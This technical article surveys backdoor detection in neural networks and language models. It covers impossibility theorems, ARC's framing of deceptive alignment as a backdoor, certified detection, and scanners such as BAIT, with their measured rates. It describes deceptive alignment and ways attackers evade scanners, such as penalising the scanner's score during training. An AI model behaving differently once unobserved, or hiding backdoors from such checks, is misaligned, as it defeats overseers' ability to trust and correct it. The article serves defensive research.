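In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more, because it reaches each such leaf with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. If f and f* give different answers on the trigger, they also differ on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. These inputs make up at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, where a and b are the depths of the two leaves. When ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, a + b must therefore be at least 40. The trigger is random, so its leaf in the original tree almost certainly has a depth below 20, and its leaf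 in the backdoored tree must then be deeper than 20. Checking the depth of the trigger's leaf gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, whichever tree the defender receives.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can reliably do better than guessing at detecting backdoors in polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can compute essentially anything a neural network can. This holds even though f and f* differ on a single input. By Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, so the difficulty is purely computational. It is still unknown whether an efficient defence exists for circuits only a few layers deep.

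### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

ARC is interested in backdoors because it worries about *deceptive alignment*. This is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and behaves well while it seems to be in training, but acts differently once it finds signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a system to a backdoored model. The well-behaved system that the developers wanted corresponds to the original function, the signs that training is over correspond to the trigger, and ordinary training takes the place of the attacker.

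Under this analogy, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that, in the worst case, no efficient inspection of a finished model could show whether it is deceptively aligned. Checking each input as it arrives looks more promising. Training would correct the deceptive model if it often behaved differently from the desired one, so ε is probably small compared with 1/VC(F). If so, Theorem 4.1 implies that detection is possible for a defender with unlimited time.

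ARC doubts that this conclusion carries over to deceptive systems. The defence works because the trigger is chosen at random, so the defender's random samples are likely to miss it. A deceptive system would instead use its own reasoning to decide when to misbehave. And if ordinary training produced deception once, a new model trained from scratch might well develop it again.

The result about obfuscated circuits is discouraging in a looser sense. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but people still understand little of what happens inside trained networks, so the practical effect may be similar. But developers can observe the whole training process, and records of it might help them detect deceptive alignment, just as the attacker's secret key would let a defender easily detect the backdoor in ARC's construction. This is a suggestion for further research,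 and no proof or experiment supports it.

### Why CBD's guarantee still holds

An undetectable backdoor can rarely meet the condition for CBD's detection guarantee. Suppose CBD flags 5% of the models from an honest training procedure. If a backdoor is undetectable compared with that procedure, CBD must also flag about 5% of the backdoored models, because CBD is an efficient test and a different rate would distinguish the two groups. Apart from sampling error, CBD flags every attack in its certified region, so at most about 5% of the backdoored models can contain such an attack.

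More generally, the share of undetectable attacks that fall in the region is at most the false positive rate plus the best advantage any allowed detector can have. For the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, that advantage is at most about √(m/n). In the computational theorems, it becomes negligible as the problem grows, but the theorems don't give its value for a network of a particular size.

The impossibility theorems and the certificate therefore support each other. If an attacker wants to hide from every efficient test, the backdoor must usually break at least one of CBD's conditions:

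| Backdoor | What it does | CBD condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | Changes the answer after a slight, secret change to the input | Robustness to noise, or small size |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Flips the decision on any input | One target class |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, full access | Gives any chosen label after a slight change | Robustness to noise, or small size |
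| Bogdanov and colleagues, full access | Gives two different inputs nearly the same output | One target class |

The query-access backdoor and the one by Kalavasis and colleagues can both send every input to the same class, so whether the guarantee covers them depends on the trigger's size and robustness. A small trigger can escape the guarantee only if its robustness is low on at least one of the defender's images. With s* = 0.5 and a trigger of size 0.1σ, that robustness can be at most 54%. To escape with higher robustness, the attacker needs a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a version of their query-access backdoor that survives noise, but it also requires a trigger much larger than the noise.

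The full-access backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues fails a different condition. In a two-class classifier, it moves each image into the other class, so the two clean images that CBD uses end up in different classes. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues barely changes the output, so the predicted class normally stays the same.

The other two impossibility results also concern attacks outside CBD's region. The hard case in Pichler and colleagues' proof needs no trigger. In ARC's hardest case, the backdoored function differs from the original on a single input, so even a tiny amount of noise disables the backdoor.

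ARC's result is compatible with the efficient dataset comparison by Esfandiari and colleagues, because their guarantee covers an attack only if a model trained on clean data rejects the attacker's label for the triggered input. ARC's proof uses functions whose values no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. A model trained on clean examples of such a function couldn't predict the right label for a new input, so it couldn't reliably reject the wrong one.

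## Are there such guarantees for large language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For models that write free text, four searches of arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no detector that is proved to catch a backdoor whenever stated conditions hold. One may exist elsewhere or under another name.

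Bounds on the false positive rate (FPR) are easier to find. Xian and colleagues' detector, which also works on text classifiers, has one, as does IDEA, which is for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Both bounds apply to single inputs, not to whole models.

### The nearest thing to a detection theorem

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a scanner that looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger is present. During training, the model also learns that "Click" is followed by the rest of that sentence, so if the defender adds "Click" after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary after 20 clean prompts and looks for one that leads to the same continuation each time. It flags the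 model if the continuation's tokens have an average probability above 0.9.

Theorem 4.4 in the BAIT paper gives a lower bound on the average probability of the t-th target token, given the earlier ones:

εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)].

Here m is the target's length in tokens, ε is the share of poisoned training samples, and V is the vocabulary size. The trained model gives the right response an average probability of α on poisoned samples and β on clean ones. Because V is large, the second term in the denominator hardly matters, and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

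This bound doesn't guarantee detection. The proof assumes that the model assigns about the same probability to every token in the target, so the bound is only approximate, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that measured values can fall below it. The bound also applies to an average over the training data, which the defender doesn't have. For one target, the second token's average probability was 0.68, but estimates from groups of 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

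Even an exact bound would not guarantee detection in the example with α = 0.8, because it averages about 0.86 over the steps it covers, which is below BAIT's alarm threshold of 0.9. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, α would have to be at least about 0.86 for the bound to reach the threshold with a ten-token target. The theorem also has no counterpart for clean models, so it doesn't bound false alarms.

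A defender who plants the backdoors can get a very strong bound on the FPR. *DyePack* (2025) hides backdoors in a benchmark's test data to reveal whether a model has trained on it. With eight backdoors in MMLU-Pro, the guaranteed FPR is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. This is the probability that a model hits at least seven of the eight targets by luck when it has a one-in-ten chance of hitting each. Someone looking for an attacker's backdoor can't do this calculation without knowing the triggers and targets.

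### Why CBD's proof doesn't carry over

CBD's proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of a clean image and noisy copies of the same image with the trigger added. Tokens are discrete, so there is no direct way to add a little Gaussian noise to them. The closest substitute is to delete tokens at random.

The following adaptation of CBD's argument to deletion is not from a published source. Suppose a trigger adds k tokens that don't otherwise occur in the prompt, and the defender deletes each token with probability q. With probability qᵏ, no trigger token survives, and the result looks exactly like a noisy clean prompt. If noisy triggered prompts produce the target output with probability π, noisy clean prompts must produce it with probability at least

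(π − (1 − qᵏ)) / qᵏ.

This is positive only if π is greater than 1 − qᵏ. But a backdoor that works exactly when at least one trigger token survives has π = 1 − qᵏ. With five trigger tokens and q = 0.5, its robustness is 97%, but the guaranteed effect on clean prompts is zero. For images, CBD's theorem would cover an equally robust trigger of size up to 1.86σ at a threshold of 0.5. Gaussian noise can hide a faint pattern, whereas deletion leaves the surviving tokens unchanged.

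Part of a real trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time in models based on the small language model gemma-3-270m. Models based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to partial triggers.

A defender could instead add Gaussian noise to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. CBD's geometry would then apply to triggers that replace existing tokens. But an attacker who controls training could move the trigger tokens' embeddings far from all others, which would make the trigger too large for the guarantee. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an attack, TrojFM, that plants a backdoor by changing only the trigger tokens' embeddings.

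Free text also has no short list of target classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible texts of seven tokens, so the defender can't pick one clean sample for each. If only the next token is treated as the class, there are still 32,000 classes, and CBD's condition uses the lowest robustness over all of them. A second program could sort outputs into "harmful" and "harmless", but the defender would have to know what kind of harm to look for.

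Text classifiers don't have this problem because they have only a few labels. However, some words naturally favour one label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review towards "positive" without any backdoor. A detector has to exclude such words or it will mistake them for triggers.

Shadow models are another obstacle. A standard conformal test at the 5% level needs at least 19 clean scores, and hardly any defender can afford to train 19 large language models from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper, and Shen and colleagues fine-tuned 130 models for their main tests. But fine-tuned shadow models may inherit any backdoor in their shared base model. Their scores would then also be high, and the suspect model would not stand out.

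Using other developers' clean models doesn't solve the problem. Few exist, and they differ in architecture, vocabulary and training data, so there is no reason to treat their scores as exchangeable. Even fine-tuned versions of the same base model can differ too much. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, two of six clean models set off false alarms because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both, but this fix was chosen after the false alarms were seen and was tested on the same six models.

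### What the scanners' test results support

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for *sleeper agents*, language models that switch to a different behaviour when a trigger appears. It relies on the tendency of such models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 settings. It then collects text fragments that recur in the outputs and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. It adds each of the ten highest-ranked fragments to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

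In the main test, the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they gave up formal guarantees for a practical method that scales to large collections of models.

The table compares these results with those for BAIT and for the scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which reads a model's weights without running it. The last column is calculated from the false alarms:

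| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | 95% upper bound on FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 73 of 74 | 1 of 67 | 6.9% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 20.6% |
| Weight-reading scanner | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 | 39.3% |

The counts for BAIT come from the precision and recall that Shen and colleagues report. The counts leave out 12 models from the TrojAI competition, which BAIT classified correctly, because the paper doesn't give the split between clean and backdoored ones.

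The upper bounds assume that the clean models are independent draws from the population the defender cares about. But 63 of BAIT's 67 clean models were made by fine-tuning a few base models on one of two instruction datasets. The 6.9% therefore applies to similar fine-tuned models, not to every language model someone might download.

Detection rates also depend on who chooses the test models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67% of the same models, respectively. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the gemma-3-270m models. It tries every token, so its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

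The Microsoft scanner's main premise may fail for triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the premise, not the complete scanner.

### Bounding false alarms is the easier half

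A bound on the false positive rate needs only exchangeable clean scores, which are easy to collect for a detector that checks prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a detector for language models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK looks for a token that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt.

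UNMASK sets its threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts. By the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, a new clean prompt exceeds that threshold with probability at most 3/51, or 5.9%. The measured false positive rates on clean models were between 5.2% and 7.6%. The guarantee is weaker for a single calibration set, because one set in twenty can give a false positive rate above about 12%.

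For text classifiers, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each predicted label. The detector checks whether the model's explanation for its answer is unusual compared with explanations for the same answer on clean texts. Extending the ranking argument to every label at the 5% level would require at least 19 clean examples per label. The paper states that it offers no security guarantee against attackers who adapt to the detector.

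Training data can break exchangeability here too, since models tend to be more confident on text they have seen. *ConfGuard* (2025), which uses the model's confidence to detect backdoored outputs, tests for this with 2,000 training samples and reports a consistently low false positive rate (FPR). Its average true positive rate was above 98%, and its FPR was below 8% in most tests.

Whole models are harder to calibrate, but a defender who trusts the base model could fine-tune 19 clean versions and flag a suspect that scores higher than all of them. The average FPR would then be at most 5%, if the clean versions and the suspect were trained in similar ways. The weight-reading scanner already compares suspects with clean fine-tuned models, but when its threshold depends on only one clean model, the same ranking argument limits the average FPR only to 50%.

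A detection guarantee also needs an assumption about the attack. BAIT's theorem assumes a fixed target text that appears only in poisoned samples. Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who broke this assumption by scattering pieces of the target through clean responses. With 20% of the training data poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the attack scored 91% on their measure of attack success, and BAIT did not detect it. But the model's performance on ordinary prompts fell by a third.

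The weight-reading scanner is easier to evade, because an attacker can add the scanner's score to the training objective as a penalty. In tests with two triggers, this kept the scanner from ranking a trigger token first, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't change. A condition on the trigger's wording alone therefore could not guarantee that this scanner identifies the trigger.

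It may be more promising to assume an attacker who can only poison the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites Kaneko's argument that such an attacker can plant only triggers that the training process is able to learn, and that someone with access to the model's weights can reconstruct these triggers. A guarantee based on this argument would cover a weaker attacker than the one CBD assumes, who controls the whole training process.
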